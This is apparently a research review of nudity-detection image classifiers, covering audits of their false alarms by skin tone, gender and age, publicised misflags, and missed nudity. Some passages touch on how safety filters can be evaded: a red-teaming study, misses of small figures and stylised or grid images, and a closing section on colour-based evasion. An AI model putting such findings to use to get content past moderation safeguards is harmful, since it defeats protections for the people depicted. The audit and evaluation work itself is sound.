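| The filter misses more nudes in greyscale and with shifted skin hue, but not in the control version | It partly depends on skin hue to detect nudity |
| It misses more nudes in greyscale only | It handles black-and-white pictures badly, whatever the hue of skin |
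| It misses as many more nudes when only the background changes hue | Unusual colours anywhere in the picture affect it |
| It stops flagging dunes and planks when their hue shifts | Skin hue can raise the score without a body |
| It flags swimmers equally often in all versions | Exposed skin, clothing or body shape causes those false alarms |
| The shift in skin hue changes the miss rate more for one skin tone group | It depends on hue more heavily for that group |

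More than one of these can be true of the same filter.

None of the five versions changes skin tone. Comparing photographs of different people would not isolate it, because pose and setting would also differ. The auditor would have to lighten or darken the skin in each photograph and leave everything else unchanged. If a photograph of a dressed woman then scored higher with lighter skin, her clothing could not explain the increase.

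The auditor should record the raw scores as well as the decisions, and count changes in both directions. Suppose a filter catches 90% of nudes in colour and 80% in greyscale. The fall of ten points might come from 15% of the pictures losing their flag and 5% gaining one. The number of pairs needed to detect it is

n = (1.96 √(b + c) + 0.84 √(b + c − (b − c)²))² / (b − c)²,

where b is the share that lose their flag and c the share that gain one. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 stand for a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. With b = 0.15 and c = 0.05, n is about 155. In a sample of that size, roughly 23 pictures would lose their flag and 8 would gain one, and the test asks whether so uneven a split could be chance. If the auditor used different photographs for the colour and greyscale versions, the same fall would take about 200 of each.

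Comparing skin tone groups takes more photographs. If recall fell by ten percentage points in one group and not at all in the other, and the filter's decision changed for 20% of the pairs in both, the auditor would need about 310 nude photographs per group to detect the difference. Tests on harmless pictures may need larger samples, because most filters flag few of them.

With two skin tone groups, 1,000 pictures of each kind of person in each group and 1,000 scenes without people, the audit would take 35,000 queries per classifier. That is feasible, since Alecci and colleagues made about 600,000 in all. It would probably be much harder to find thousands of nude photographs that the people in them have agreed to share for research, with enough dark-skinned people among them.

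## Audits of false alarms by skin tone, gender and age

The published audits of nudity filters show which groups get more false alarms. They compare photographs of different people, so they can't hold clothing, pose and setting constant as edited versions of the same photograph would. The 2024 audit by Leu and colleagues is the most detailed and also included pictures without people.

### Three classifiers and a control set

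Leu and colleagues ran three classifiers exactly as released: the convolutional network built on InceptionV3, LAION's small CLIP classifier and the Stable Diffusion safety checker. They used a cut-off of 0.7 for both the convolutional network and LAION's classifier.

The photographs came from two collections in which crowd workers had labelled the people. Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) has about 3 million captioned pictures gathered automatically from the web, and MSCOCO is a smaller Microsoft collection of everyday scenes. The audit used only pictures in which everyone had the same label, for example all women. As a control, the researchers randomly drew 11,685 pictures from PASS, which contains no people.

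They treated every picture as harmless, so they counted every flag as a false positive:

| Classifier | Control set, no people | MSCOCO | GCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 10 of 11,685 (0.09%) | 49 of 11,628 (0.4%) | 68 of 11,106 (0.6%) |
| LAION's CLIP classifier | 1 (0.01%) | 249 (2.1%) | 834 (7.5%) |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 131 (1.1%) | 144 (1.2%) | 520 (4.7%) |

(The paper prints 0.397% for the convolutional network on the control set, but 10 of 11,685 is 0.086%. It therefore flagged pictures with people about five times as often on MSCOCO, although the paper describes the two rates as similar.)

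LAION's classifier seems to need a person in the picture, because it flagged only one picture in the whole control set. If skin-coloured pixels were enough to trigger it, it should have flagged more, such as pictures of sand, wood or bread. The paper does not report how many control pictures had skin-like colours, but even if only 1% did, that would be about 117 pictures with at most one false alarm.

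The Stable Diffusion checker flagged pictures without people almost as often as it flagged MSCOCO photographs of people, so skin evidently has nothing to do with many of its errors.

Some of the flags on GCC may be correct. Google had filtered pornography out of it, but nobody checked each of the 11,106 pictures for this audit. Leu and colleagues suspect that GCC contains more suggestive material than MSCOCO. A group that appears more often in such pictures would have a higher "false positive" rate even with a perfect classifier.

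### Lighter and darker skin

All three classifiers flagged lighter-skinned people more often in both collections. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Classifier and collection | Lighter-skinned people flagged | Darker-skinned people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, GCC | 63 of 8,607: 0.73% (0.57–0.94%) | 1 of 1,048: 0.10% (0.02–0.54%) |
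| LAION's classifier, GCC | 719 of 8,607: 8.35% (7.8–9.0%) | 20 of 1,048: 1.91% (1.2–2.9%) |
| Stable Diffusion checker, GCC | 447 of 8,607: 5.19% (4.7–5.7%) | 17 of 1,048: 1.62% (1.0–2.6%) |
| Convolutional network, MSCOCO | 52 of 10,635: 0.49% (0.37–0.64%) | 3 of 1,358: 0.22% (0.08–0.65%) |
| LAION's classifier, MSCOCO | 250 of 10,635: 2.35% (2.1–2.7%) | 16 of 1,358: 1.18% (0.7–1.9%) |
| Stable Diffusion checker, MSCOCO | 169 of 10,635: 1.59% (1.4–1.8%) | 10 of 1,358: 0.74% (0.4–1.4%) |

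The intervals come from Wilson's formula,

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share flagged, n the number of pictures and z is 1.96. The simpler textbook formula breaks down when there are very few flags. For 1 picture in 1,048, it gives an interval that extends below zero.

The convolutional network's ratio on GCC, nearly eight to one, is the largest but is based on the least evidence. The network flagged only one picture of a darker-skinned person, and a second would have halved the ratio. Chance is still an unlikely explanation. If the rates were equal, about 7 of the 64 flagged pictures would show darker-skinned people, and one or none would do so less than 1% of the time. On MSCOCO, equal rates would give about six such pictures and the network flagged three, a difference that chance could easily produce. The evidence for the two CLIP filters' gaps is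 much stronger.

The skin-tone labels behind these counts are less reliable than they appear. To label GCC, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, had three workers look at a cropped picture of each person and choose one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use. All three chose the same type for only 27% of people. Merging the six types into "lighter" and "darker" raised full agreement to 80%, which is why later audits use two groups.

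Random labelling mistakes would make the two groups look more alike than they are, so the true gap could be larger. But lighting could bias the comparison. Garcia and colleagues note that it affects how workers judge skin tone, and dim light might also lower a classifier's score. If so, part of the gap would be due to lighting rather than skin tone.

### Women, men and children

For two of the three classifiers, gender made a bigger difference than skin tone:

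| Classifier | Women, GCC | Men, GCC | Women, MSCOCO | Men, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 1.25% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 0.24% |
| LAION's classifier | 18.53% | 0.66% | 5.12% | 0.80% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 5.55% | 4.11% | 1.25% | 1.24% |

LAION's classifier flagged about 748 of the 4,037 GCC pictures of women and about 47 of the 7,069 pictures of men. These add up to 795 flags, but the paper elsewhere gives 834 for the same pictures. Even if all 39 missing flags were for pictures of men, the rate for women would still be about 15 times as high. Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sport, eating or posing for the camera. Many of the flagged men had features that people associate with femininity.

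The Stable Diffusion checker had almost no gender gap on MSCOCO, where it flagged 45 of 3,611 pictures of women and 99 of 8,017 pictures of men. Its skin tone gap was larger than its gender gap in both collections, while the other two classifiers showed the reverse. Leu and colleagues conclude that skin tone may have less influence than gender, which is true of the classifiers they tested as a group but not of this one.

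Only GCC had age labels. The paper's text contradicts its own table here. According to the text, the convolutional network and LAION's classifier flagged children (up to 14) most, and the checker flagged young people (15 to 29) most. In the table, LAION's classifier and the checker are the other way round:

| Classifier | Children | Young people | Adults | Seniors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 8 of 745 (1.1%) | 23 of 2,535 (0.9%) | 11 of 2,980 (0.4%) | 0 of 223 |
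| LAION's classifier | 9 (1.2%) | 312 (12.3%) | 105 (3.5%) | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 68 (9.1%) | 172 (6.8%) | 119 (4.0%) | 13 (5.8%) |

The table is probably right, because its totals match the two classifiers' overall rates on GCC more closely than they would if the rows were swapped. Either way, children had the highest rate for two of the three classifiers. For the convolutional network, the difference between children and young people is too small to be meaningful.

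Many of the flagged pictures of children showed babies who were naked or in nappies. This suggests that exposed skin was a cause, because a baby in a nappy shows a lot of skin but nothing that most policies forbid. LAION's classifier fits this explanation less well, because it flagged young people ten times as often as children. But most of the children in GCC were not babies, so the comparison is weak evidence of how that classifier treats bare skin.

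### Where the heat maps pointed

Leu and colleagues then made heat maps of the false alarms, using a different method for each kind of network. Grad-CAM, which they used for the convolutional network, works with the grids of values that a late layer produces. Each grid A_k records how strongly one learned feature appears at each position. The method calculates how much the score s would change if the values in a grid changed slightly, averages this over the grid to get a weight α_k, and adds up the weighted grids:

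map = max(0, Σ α_k A_k).

Setting the map's negative values to zero leaves only the areas that raise the score. The last grids in InceptionV3 are 8 by 8, so if the map uses them, each cell covers about 37 by 37 pixels of a 299-by-299 image. A red cell over a small face therefore can't show whether the lips or the cheeks raised the score.

They used RISE on the two CLIP filters. RISE resembles the occlusion test that Compton ran on Clarifai's model, but it hides random regions in many copies of a picture. A pixel's importance is the filter's average score for the copies in which that pixel stayed visible.

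The convolutional network's confident mistakes were on pictures of hands, women's faces and people eating. Leu and colleagues could not tell whether the network had linked open mouths with sex or was reacting to close-ups of faces. They thought exposed skin contributed substantially to the mistakes on the eating and hand pictures. Hue could also be involved, because a close-up of a hand or a face is mostly bare skin, like the portraits that the colour-counting detectors flagged.

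With LAION's classifier, the maps centred on faces in almost every picture, even in sexually suggestive ones. In one photograph, the map highlighted a woman's face, although the man beside her was showing much more skin. This is hard to reconcile with a classifier that mainly measures bare skin, let alone skin hue, since the man had more of both. Exposed skin seemed to affect this classifier less than it affected the convolutional network.

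The maps for the Stable Diffusion checker highlighted women's faces less often. In pictures of someone eating, the maps highlighted the food instead of the mouth. This is consistent with the checker's false alarms on pictures of sausages and doughnuts with no people in them.

The researchers chose the published maps as examples and did not report how often each pattern occurred. They also published no maps for pictures that the classifiers correctly passed. LAION's classifier might respond to faces in most pictures of people, whether or not it flags them.

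### Rival explanations for the skin tone gap

A classifier that had learned skin hue mainly from light-skinned nudes would produce a gap in this direction. So would several other causes.

Gender can confound comparisons by skin tone because the two skin tone groups differ in their share of women. In the GCC annotations, Garcia and colleagues counted 13,651 White men among 22,098 White people, so at most 38% of the White people were women. Of the 3,664 Black people, 823, or 22.5%, were women. A classifier that flags women more often will flag the lighter-skinned group more often even if it ignores skin tone.

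The audit doesn't report rates for lighter-skinned women, darker-skinned women and so on, which would settle how much of the gap this explains. A rough estimate is possible if White and Black people stand in for the two skin tone groups. If gender were the only thing that mattered, a group in which a share w are women would have the rate

w × (rate for women) + (1 − w) × (rate for men).

For LAION's classifier on GCC, that gives 0.38 × 18.53% + 0.62 × 0.66%, or about 7.5%, for the lighter group. The same sum for all three classifiers gives:

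| Classifier, GCC | Expected for lighter group | Expected for darker group | Expected gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| LAION's classifier | 7.5% | 4.7% | 2.8 points | 6.4 points |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 4.7% | 4.4% | 0.2 points | 3.6 points |

Gender may explain a little under half of the gap for LAION's classifier. For gender to explain all of it, women would have to make up 43% of the lighter-skinned pictures and only 7% of the darker-skinned ones, which seems unlikely. If only gender mattered, the convolutional network would be expected to flag about five pictures of darker-skinned people. It flagged one, and chance would produce one or none about 5% of the time, so the evidence for a separate skin tone effect is weak. Gender explains almost none of the checker's gap.

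These estimates are crude because the darker-skinned group also includes many people whom the workers did not label as Black, and because the shares describe people, while the audit counted pictures.

Clothing and pose could account for much of what remains. A five-class NSFW model with the same convolutional design, or a similar one, gives high scores to swimwear. *Large image datasets* (2020) reports running this model over ImageNet and adding up its scores for "hentai", "porn" and "sexy". Pictures in the category for two-piece bikinis averaged 0.859. Kim and colleagues found that LAION's classifier also confuses bikinis with nudity. If lighter-skinned women in GCC appear more often in beach or fashion pictures, they will get more false alarms for that reason.

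Nobody has measured clothing in the audited pictures, but the annotations show other differences between the groups. The workers described 43% of the women and 21% of the men as posing, and 5% of the women and 27% of the men as doing sport. Lighter-skinned people also took up more of the picture on average than darker-skinned people. A larger figure means a larger face, more visible skin and more skin-coloured pixels, any of which might raise a classifier's score. Comparing people of similar size and similar skin exposure, measured with a ratio like the one Abdel Magid and colleagues used, would remove much of this uncertainty.

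Another possibility is that light-skinned women dominated the nude pictures used in training, so the classifier treats such women as a sign of nudity even when they are dressed. This would produce both the gender gap and the skin tone gap in LAION's classifier, and it fits the heat maps centred on women's faces. Testing this explanation requires the training pictures. LAION has not explained how it chose its roughly 242,000 examples, and the size of the convolutional network's training set is unknown.

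Sensitivity to light skin hues doesn't explain the results for LAION's classifier well. Most of the men in GCC had light skin, but the classifier flagged fewer than 1% of men. It also flagged almost nothing in the control set. Light skin evidently isn't enough by itself to trigger a flag, though it might still raise the score when the picture shows a woman.

The evidence for a skin-tone effect is stronger for the Stable Diffusion checker, which flagged lighter-skinned people two to three times as often as darker-skinned people in both collections, but women and men at nearly the same rate. Using skin colour as a cue for nudity is only one possible explanation. The checker has no NSFW training set, so any bias would have to come from CLIP or from the 17 stored concepts. Garcia and colleagues point out that web captions tend to mention skin tone when a person has dark skin but not when the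 person has light skin. CLIP may therefore place pictures of dark-skinned people closer to words about race and further from the stored concepts. The checker would then flag them less often even if it did not treat any range of colours as a sign of nudity.

### Whose nudity gets through

Leu and colleagues did not measure false negative rates, so their audit doesn't show whose nudity the classifiers miss. A low false positive rate for a group can mean that a classifier recognises harmless pictures of its members well, or that it rarely gives any picture of them a high score. In one test by AlDahoul and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation model raised no false alarms but missed many of the explicit pictures.

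Miss rates would also help decide between the rival explanations. Suppose a classifier flags pictures that score above 0.7, and it scores darker-skinned people 0.15 lower than lighter-skinned people in otherwise identical pictures. It would wrongly flag a dressed light-skinned woman who scores 0.75, but not a dark-skinned woman in the same clothes, who scores 0.60. Among nudes, it would catch a light-skinned person who scores 0.80 and miss a dark-skinned person who scores 0.65. If the gap in false alarms comes only from swimwear, however, the classifier should catch nudes of both groups equally often.

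The two cases need opposite remedies. Raising the threshold for everyone would reduce the false alarms, but in the first case it would let through even more pictures of naked dark-skinned people, including any posted without their consent.

### Audits of generated pictures

Garcia and colleagues tested the Stable Diffusion checker a year before the larger audit. They used Stable Diffusion to generate one picture from each of 4,614 GCC captions and recorded which pictures the checker flagged. They then grouped the flags by the people in the photographs that the captions originally described.

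The checker flagged 36 pictures, according to the text. The percentages in the accompanying table fit 31, and imply these counts:

| People in the original photograph | Captions | Generated pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,617 | 16 (1.0%) |
| Men | 1,950 | 11 (0.6%) |
| Lighter-skinned | 3,166 | 25 (0.8%) |
| Darker-skinned | 318 | 1 (0.3%) |

The skin tone difference is in the same direction as in the 2024 audit, but one flagged picture isn't enough to establish it. The confidence interval for the darker-skinned group runs from 0.06% to 1.8%, which easily includes the rate for the lighter-skinned group. Garcia and colleagues saw no prominent difference by skin tone and emphasized the difference by gender.

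The labels also describe the people in the original photographs rather than those in the generated pictures. Stable Diffusion often drew White men when a caption used neutral words such as "person", so a caption from a photograph of a dark-skinned woman could produce a picture of someone else. And if captions about women produce more sexual pictures, the checker may be right to flag more of those pictures. The 2024 audit avoided both problems by using real photographs.

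In *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, Hao, Kumar and colleagues at Google (2023) found that the gender gap in blocked images varied with the prompts used to generate them. They generated 40,904 images, scored them for sexual content with a classifier, and considered a hypothetical filter that would block the top 5%. When prompts did not mention gender, the filter would have blocked 4.8% of the pictures of feminine-looking people and 3.1% of those of masculine-looking people. When prompts specified gender, the rates were almost equal, at 3.6% and 3.7%. When pairs of prompts differed only in the gender word, such as requests for a female and a male doctor in an office, the gap reversed, with 1.2% blocked for feminine-looking people and 2.4% for masculine-looking people.

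The same classifier at the same threshold produced a gap against women, no gap or a gap against men, depending on the prompts. People's clothing and activities probably differed between the three sets of pictures. The gender gap in the 2024 audit is far larger, but it too could shrink if women and men appeared in matching scenes. Hao and colleagues did not compare skin tones.

For *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) used two versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 26,400 portraits of Asian, Black and White women and men, with words such as "happy" or "untrustworthy" in the prompts. An NSFW classifier flagged women more often than men. The generators also gave women more bare skin at the neck, shoulders and chest, so some of the difference could be a correct response to the images. The paper also reports flag rates by race but draws no conclusion about race.

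Their classifier has the same five classes as the convolutional network in the 2024 audit and is probably a version of it, so their results don't independently confirm that nudity filters in general treat women differently. Their measure also included the "sexy" class, whereas Leu and colleagues counted only high scores for "porn".

Gender can correlate with skin tone in generated images, as it does in web photographs. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), raters put 86.5% of generated portraits in the three lightest Fitzpatrick types, and women generated from neutral prompts tended to have the lightest skin. A classifier that flagged only women in such a collection would also appear to be biased against light skin.

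Automatic labels add another source of error. On neutral portraits from the older generator, Doh and colleagues found that the gender classifier DeepFace recognised only 32.5% of Black women as women, compared with 56% of White women and at least 99.5% of men in each group. An audit that relied on DeepFace would count most Black women as men. Another classifier, FairFace, labelled at least 95% of every group correctly, so the choice of labelling software could change an audit's result.

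### Refusals when only the race word changes

In *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, Castleman and Korolova (2025) compared groups more simply, by changing only the word for race in a prompt. They sent Meta's image generator requests for sexualised pictures of girls, which a safe system should refuse. The system refused requests about Black girls less often than requests about White or Asian girls.

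The differences were not statistically significant. The researchers sent at least 15 requests per prompt. With 15 requests in each group, even 15 refusals in one group and 11 in the other would not be a significant difference at the usual 5% level.

The difference is in the same direction as in the photo audits, where darker-skinned people also triggered fewer flags. But a refusal doesn't show which part of the system caused it. Changing the wording greatly changed the refusal rate, which suggests that a text filter made many of the decisions without an image to examine. The result is stronger evidence of unequal protection by the whole system than of how an image classifier uses skin colour.

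### Filters in current use

The classifiers in the 2024 audit are old, and many filters now use vision-language models. *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) tested such models on the GCC pictures that Garcia and colleagues had labelled. Two were stricter with pictures of men, and another two removed more pictures of women. Models that explained their decisions were not consistently fairer.

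The earlier gender gap depends on the model as well as the photographs. If it arose only because women in GCC appeared in more revealing pictures, every filter should be more likely to flag women, but two of these models were more likely to flag men. The comparison isn't exact, because a general moderation model may also remove pictures for violence or weapons, and men may appear in more of those. The study compared false positive rates by gender but not by skin tone.

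As of December 2026, no published audit appears to report false alarms by skin tone for the nudity filter in a current commercial product. Recent studies of such products mostly examine the people in the images they generate. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), for example, measured gender and skin tone in images from Google's and OpenAI's models but did not record which images their filters blocked.

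An audit of a different kind of classifier offers a better method. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) examined models that score how good a picture looks. It used 1,470 photographs of real faces and isolated the effect of skin lightness within each image, so that differences between people could not distort the result. It measured lightness with the individual typology angle,

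ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π,

where L* is the lightness of the skin and b* its yellowness. With b* at 15, skin with a lightness of 70 has an angle of about 53 degrees, and skin with a lightness of 40 has an angle of about −34 degrees. Unlike two broad groups, this scale can show whether a score rises steadily as skin gets lighter.

The same study found that simple audits with synthetic pictures got both the size and the direction of the bias wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about auditing nudity filters with generated people, because using a generator to change someone's race may also change the clothes, lighting and pose.

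## Harmless pictures flagged and nudity missed in use

People suspect nudity filters of reacting to skin colour mostly because police, shopkeepers and bloggers noticed mistakes while using them, the best known involving pictures of deserts.

### Deserts, onions and patent drawings

In December 2017, Mark Stokes, head of digital and electronics forensics at London's Metropolitan Police, told The Telegraph that the force's image recognition software sometimes mistook deserts for indecent images. Many people have desert screensavers, he said, and the software "picks it up thinking it is skin colour". *British police AI keeps tagging desert photos as ‘nudes’* (Bayle, 2017) and Gizmodo both reported his remarks from the same interview, so they don't independently confirm the error.

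Stokes was well placed to know that the error happened, but his explanation may have been a guess. Neither report mentions a test, such as scoring the same screensaver with the sand turned blue, or explains how the software worked. If the software counted skin-coloured pixels, as the police tools File Hound and NuDetective did, colour almost certainly caused the error, but the case would then not be evidence about trained networks. If the software was a neural network, the smooth curves of the dunes may have mattered as much as their colour. The same uncertainty about shape and colour applies to the synthetic deserts that Yahoo's open_nsfw scored highly.

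An examiner who says "sometimes" could also mean almost any error rate. If the pictures the force searches include 20,000 of deserts, software that wrongly flags 1% of those would produce 200 false alarms, and software that flags half would produce 10,000.

In a later statement, *Met considers AI to quickly identify child sexual abuse victims*, the force said it was talking to several companies about using AI to grade abuse images and was testing how it could work, with specialist officers making the decisions. The statement doesn't mention the 2017 software or how well the newer tools handle landscapes.

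In 2020, Facebook rejected an advert for onion seeds from a garden shop in Newfoundland as "overtly sexual". The BBC's *Why some onions were too sexy for Facebook* reports that the picture showed Walla Walla onions piled in a wicker basket, with sliced onion beside them. Facebook apologised and blamed its automated technology. The shop's manager thought the round shapes had suggested breasts or buttocks. This variety has light brown skin, so colour could have contributed too, but nobody reported trying the advert with red onions. Facebook's rule for adverts also covered anything "sexually suggestive", which is broader than nudity.

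The largest collection of such errors comes from Tumblr, a blogging site that banned adult content in December 2018 and enforced the ban with an automated classifier. *What Tumblr's Ban on 'Adult Content' Actually Did*, by the digital rights group EFF, reports that Tumblr flagged pictures from design patents posted by Sarah Burstein, a law professor. They showed a boot scraper, a tyre, a coat hanger, several pillows and many other objects. Almost all were black-and-white line drawings, so skin hue can't explain these errors.

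Hue is an unlikely explanation for several other Tumblr errors as well:

- The filter hid two of four pictures that Tumblr itself had published as examples of allowed content, as Techdirt's *Filters Suck Out Loud* (2018) reported. One appeared to be a breast ultrasound, which is normally grey.
- The Independent mentioned vases and mannequins, which resemble bodies in outline, though a mannequin can also be skin-coloured.
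- In The Irish Times' *Tumblr adult content ban*, the examples include an actor in a selection of suits and an oil painting of Jesus in a loincloth. The painting shows real areas of painted skin, so hue or exposed skin might explain that one.

In *Nipples, memes, and algorithmic failure*, Pilipets and Paasonen (2020) studied 7,306 Tumblr posts about the ban. Citing the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, they wrote that skin-coloured pictures containing body shapes easily become false positives. This may well be true, but their study doesn't test it, because they collected users' complaints and had no access to the classifier's scores. Their own examples of errors include whales, dolphins and the orange cartoon cat Garfield.

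### What these cases can show

A case report can show that an error happened, but not how often such errors happen or what causes them. The Week's *Tumblr apologises as ‘lazy’ porn ban comes into effect* reported that Tumblr had admitted to "too many wrongfully flagged posts", but the admission included no error rate. The company was checking tens of billions of pictures and videos, so even a very accurate filter could have made millions of mistakes, enough for users to fill a hashtag with absurd examples.

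The examples that spread are also unrepresentative. The most widely shared picture in Pilipets and Paasonen's data, with 176,664 likes, reblogs and comments, was a screenshot of Tumblr flagging its own announcement of the new policy. People share such errors because they are funny. A wrongly flagged holiday photograph of someone in a bikini is less funny, and its owner may not want to draw attention to it, so case reports probably overstate how often filters flag onions and deserts compared with swimmers. In the audit by Leu and colleagues, LAION's classifier flagged almost no pictures without people but hundreds of pictures of women.

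Old cases also become less relevant when companies replace their filters. Tumblr changed its classifier after the software company Automattic bought the site in 2019, according to Engadget's *Tumblr will review its moderation algorithms after a porn ban-related settlement*. Under its settlement with New York City's human rights commission, Tumblr agreed to re-examine about 3,000 successful appeals for signs of bias. Those appeals could have shown which kinds of picture the filter got wrong, though only among users who appealed. Users complained again in 2025 that Tumblr was labelling harmless posts as "mature" (Perez, 2025, *Tumblr’s content-filtering systems have been falsely flagging posts as ‘mature’*).

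Tumblr's users also complained that pornographic spam accounts survived the ban. But many of these accounts posted pictures of clothed people and put the pornography behind links, so an image classifier could have been right about every picture and still missed the accounts. Measuring missed nudity requires pictures that people have labelled.

### Real and generated pictures

*UnsafeBench*, the labelled collection whose pictures Alecci and colleagues later used, contains 10,146 images. It drew them from searches for 158 unsafe keywords in LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, and on Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures made mostly with Stable Diffusion. Its researchers sorted the results into safe and unsafe and discarded 2,786 that they couldn't judge, which left 5,060 real and 5,086 generated images. They assigned the unsafe ones to 11 categories, including sexual content.

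Even people found the pictures difficult to judge. Agreement between annotators was 0.47 across all categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the classifiers' apparent mistakes may therefore involve pictures that people would also disagree about.

Seven of the eight classifiers tested covered sexual content. The researchers measured their performance with the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

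where P is precision and R is recall, the share of sexual images that the classifier catches.

| Classifier | Real images | Generated images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.833 | 0.727 | −0.106 |
| LAION's CLIP classifier | 0.783 | 0.678 | −0.105 |
| NudeNet (whole-picture version) | 0.650 | 0.596 | −0.054 |
| MultiHeaded, a CLIP classifier trained on generated images | 0.692 | 0.815 | +0.123 |
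| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | −0.039 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | −0.039 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | +0.192 |

The last three are general vision-language models that newer ones have since replaced.

F1 can change even if a classifier's error rates stay the same. For example, a classifier that catches 90% of sexual images and flags 10% of harmless ones has an F1 score of 0.90 if half of the test images are sexual. If only a fifth are, a larger share of its flags are wrong and the score drops to 0.78, a bigger fall than any in the table. But a different mix of images can't explain all the results, because it would move every classifier's score in the same direction, and here two scores rose while five fell. At least some of the classifiers must have responded differently to generated pictures.

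Training data is a likely reason. MultiHeaded was trained only on generated images and did better on them, while NudeNet and LAION's classifier were trained on real photographs and did worse on generated ones. LLaVA's large improvement fits this explanation less well, since it wasn't trained specifically to recognise unsafe generated images.

The researchers pooled the images missed by the Stable Diffusion checker, LAION's classifier and NudeNet, and sorted them into four groups by the similarity of their CLIP embeddings. They then looked at the picture nearest the centre of each group. Among the generated images, two groups showed nudity in an artistic style, and the other two showed grids of smaller pictures. The classifiers rarely missed realistic nudity in real photographs.

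Artistic style is an ambiguous clue, because a digital painting can change the hue of skin as well as its texture and shading. The researchers ran a follow-up test that repainted photographs as oil paintings, but it had the same problem. They also compared the noise, edges and complexity of real and generated images, but not their colours.

The grids are more informative about colour. A grid of four small nudes contains roughly as many skin-coloured pixels as one large nude, so a filter that measured the area of skin hue should catch both. But each breast in the grid is half as wide and half as tall, which makes it harder to recognise. One would therefore expect a classifier that has to recognise the body to miss the grids, as happened here. This evidence is only suggestive, because one picture per group can't show what the rest looked like, and some grids may have contained harmless pictures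 too.

Finding four groups does not rule out an effect of colour either. CLIP embeddings mostly group pictures by subject and style, so this method would not reveal missed nudes with unusual colours if they were spread across all four groups.

### NudeNet on easy pictures

Researchers who try to remove nudity from image generators often use NudeNet's body-part detector to check their results. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the detector's reliability on equal numbers of nude and harmless pictures from NudeNet's own dataset, LAION's web images and images generated by Stable Diffusion.

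They then chose 300 easily recognised nudes from each source, paired them with harmless pictures and checked the results by hand. They call the main result "overall accuracy", but define it as the share of nude pictures in which the detector found at least one exposed body part. An overall accuracy of 68% therefore means it found no exposed body parts in 96 of 300 nudes.

| Source | Nudes missed, full test | Harmless pictures flagged, full test | Easy nudes missed |
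|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet's own dataset | 50% | 0.5% | 96 of 300 (32%) |
| LAION web images | 49% | 0.7% | 126 of 300 (42%) |
| Generated by Stable Diffusion | 43% | 0.2% | 80 of 300 (27%) |

(The false positive rates follow from the paper's figures for precision and recall. The paper's text gives the overall accuracy on easy pictures as 68% to 73.33%, but its table also lists 58% for the LAION images. The lower figure is plausible, because the detector missed the most body parts in that set.)

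The detector also missed individual body parts in pictures where it found others. Liu and colleagues report that it missed 21% of body parts in the easy pictures from NudeNet's dataset. The true rate is higher, because they divided 379 misses by 1,800 (300 pictures times six types of body part), which includes parts that a picture didn't show. If each picture showed two of the six types on average, the detector missed 379 of 600 visible parts, or 63%.

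Unfamiliar style probably doesn't explain these misses, because the detector missed more nudes in its own dataset than among generated pictures. Small or hidden figures can't explain much either, since the researchers picked pictures with obvious nudity. The detector's threshold may have been too high. It flagged so few harmless pictures that a lower threshold could probably have caught many more nudes with few extra false alarms, but Liu and colleagues don't report results at other thresholds.

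Most of the easy nudes presumably showed plenty of skin in ordinary colours, yet the detector missed between a quarter and two fifths of them. Skin hue is evidently not enough to trigger a detection with this detector at this threshold, though it could still help distinguish breasts from other round shapes. The results aren't broken down by skin tone, so they don't show whether the detector misses dark-skinned people more often.

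A classifier can also miss nudity, whatever the skin colour, because it was built for another purpose. Liu and colleagues found that Q16, a CLIP classifier for harmful images in general, missed 94% of the generated nudes. *UnsafeBench* left Q16 out of its sexual category because the classifier's definition of harm doesn't cover sexual content.

### Small figures and busy scenes

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* that classifiers, including vision-language models, missed between 4.1% and 36% of a large synthetic set of nude and sexual images in which harmless parts of the scene varied. Varying the surroundings doesn't by itself change skin hue, so hue isn't the obvious explanation, but it can change how much of the picture the body fills and what else the classifier responds to. Goh's experiments with open_nsfw had already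 suggested that pleasant scenery lowers the score.

The size of the person in the picture could matter a great deal. Suppose a photograph is 3,000 pixels high and a naked person in it is 300 pixels tall. The convolutional network in the 2024 audit shrinks pictures to 299 by 299 pixels, which would leave that person about 30 pixels tall. A nipple would then cover less than one pixel, so the network would have almost nothing to recognise.

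A colour-counting filter would miss the same picture, because the person's skin covers only a tiny share of it. Both kinds of filter miss small figures, so we can't tell from these misses which kind a network resembles. The same is true of AlDahoul and colleagues' photographs of naked people in supermarkets and snowy landscapes, many of which OpenAI's moderation model missed. To separate the two explanations, a test would have to change the figures' colour but not their size.

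### Whether a colour cue makes evasion easy

A cue can cause false alarms without being necessary for detecting nudity. So if a filter mistakes sand for skin, that doesn't show that anyone can get nudity past it by changing the colours, though critics sometimes argue that it does.

A simple invented classifier shows why. It adds up its evidence as

z = −3 + 2h + 1.5t + 4b

and turns the total into a score with 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Here h is 1 if the picture has a lot of skin hue and 0 if not, t does the same for smooth texture, and b runs from 0 to 1 depending on how clearly exposed body parts are visible. The filter blocks scores above 0.6.

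| Picture | Score in colour | Score without skin hue |
|---|---|---|
| Sand dune (b = 0) | 0.62, blocked | 0.18, allowed |
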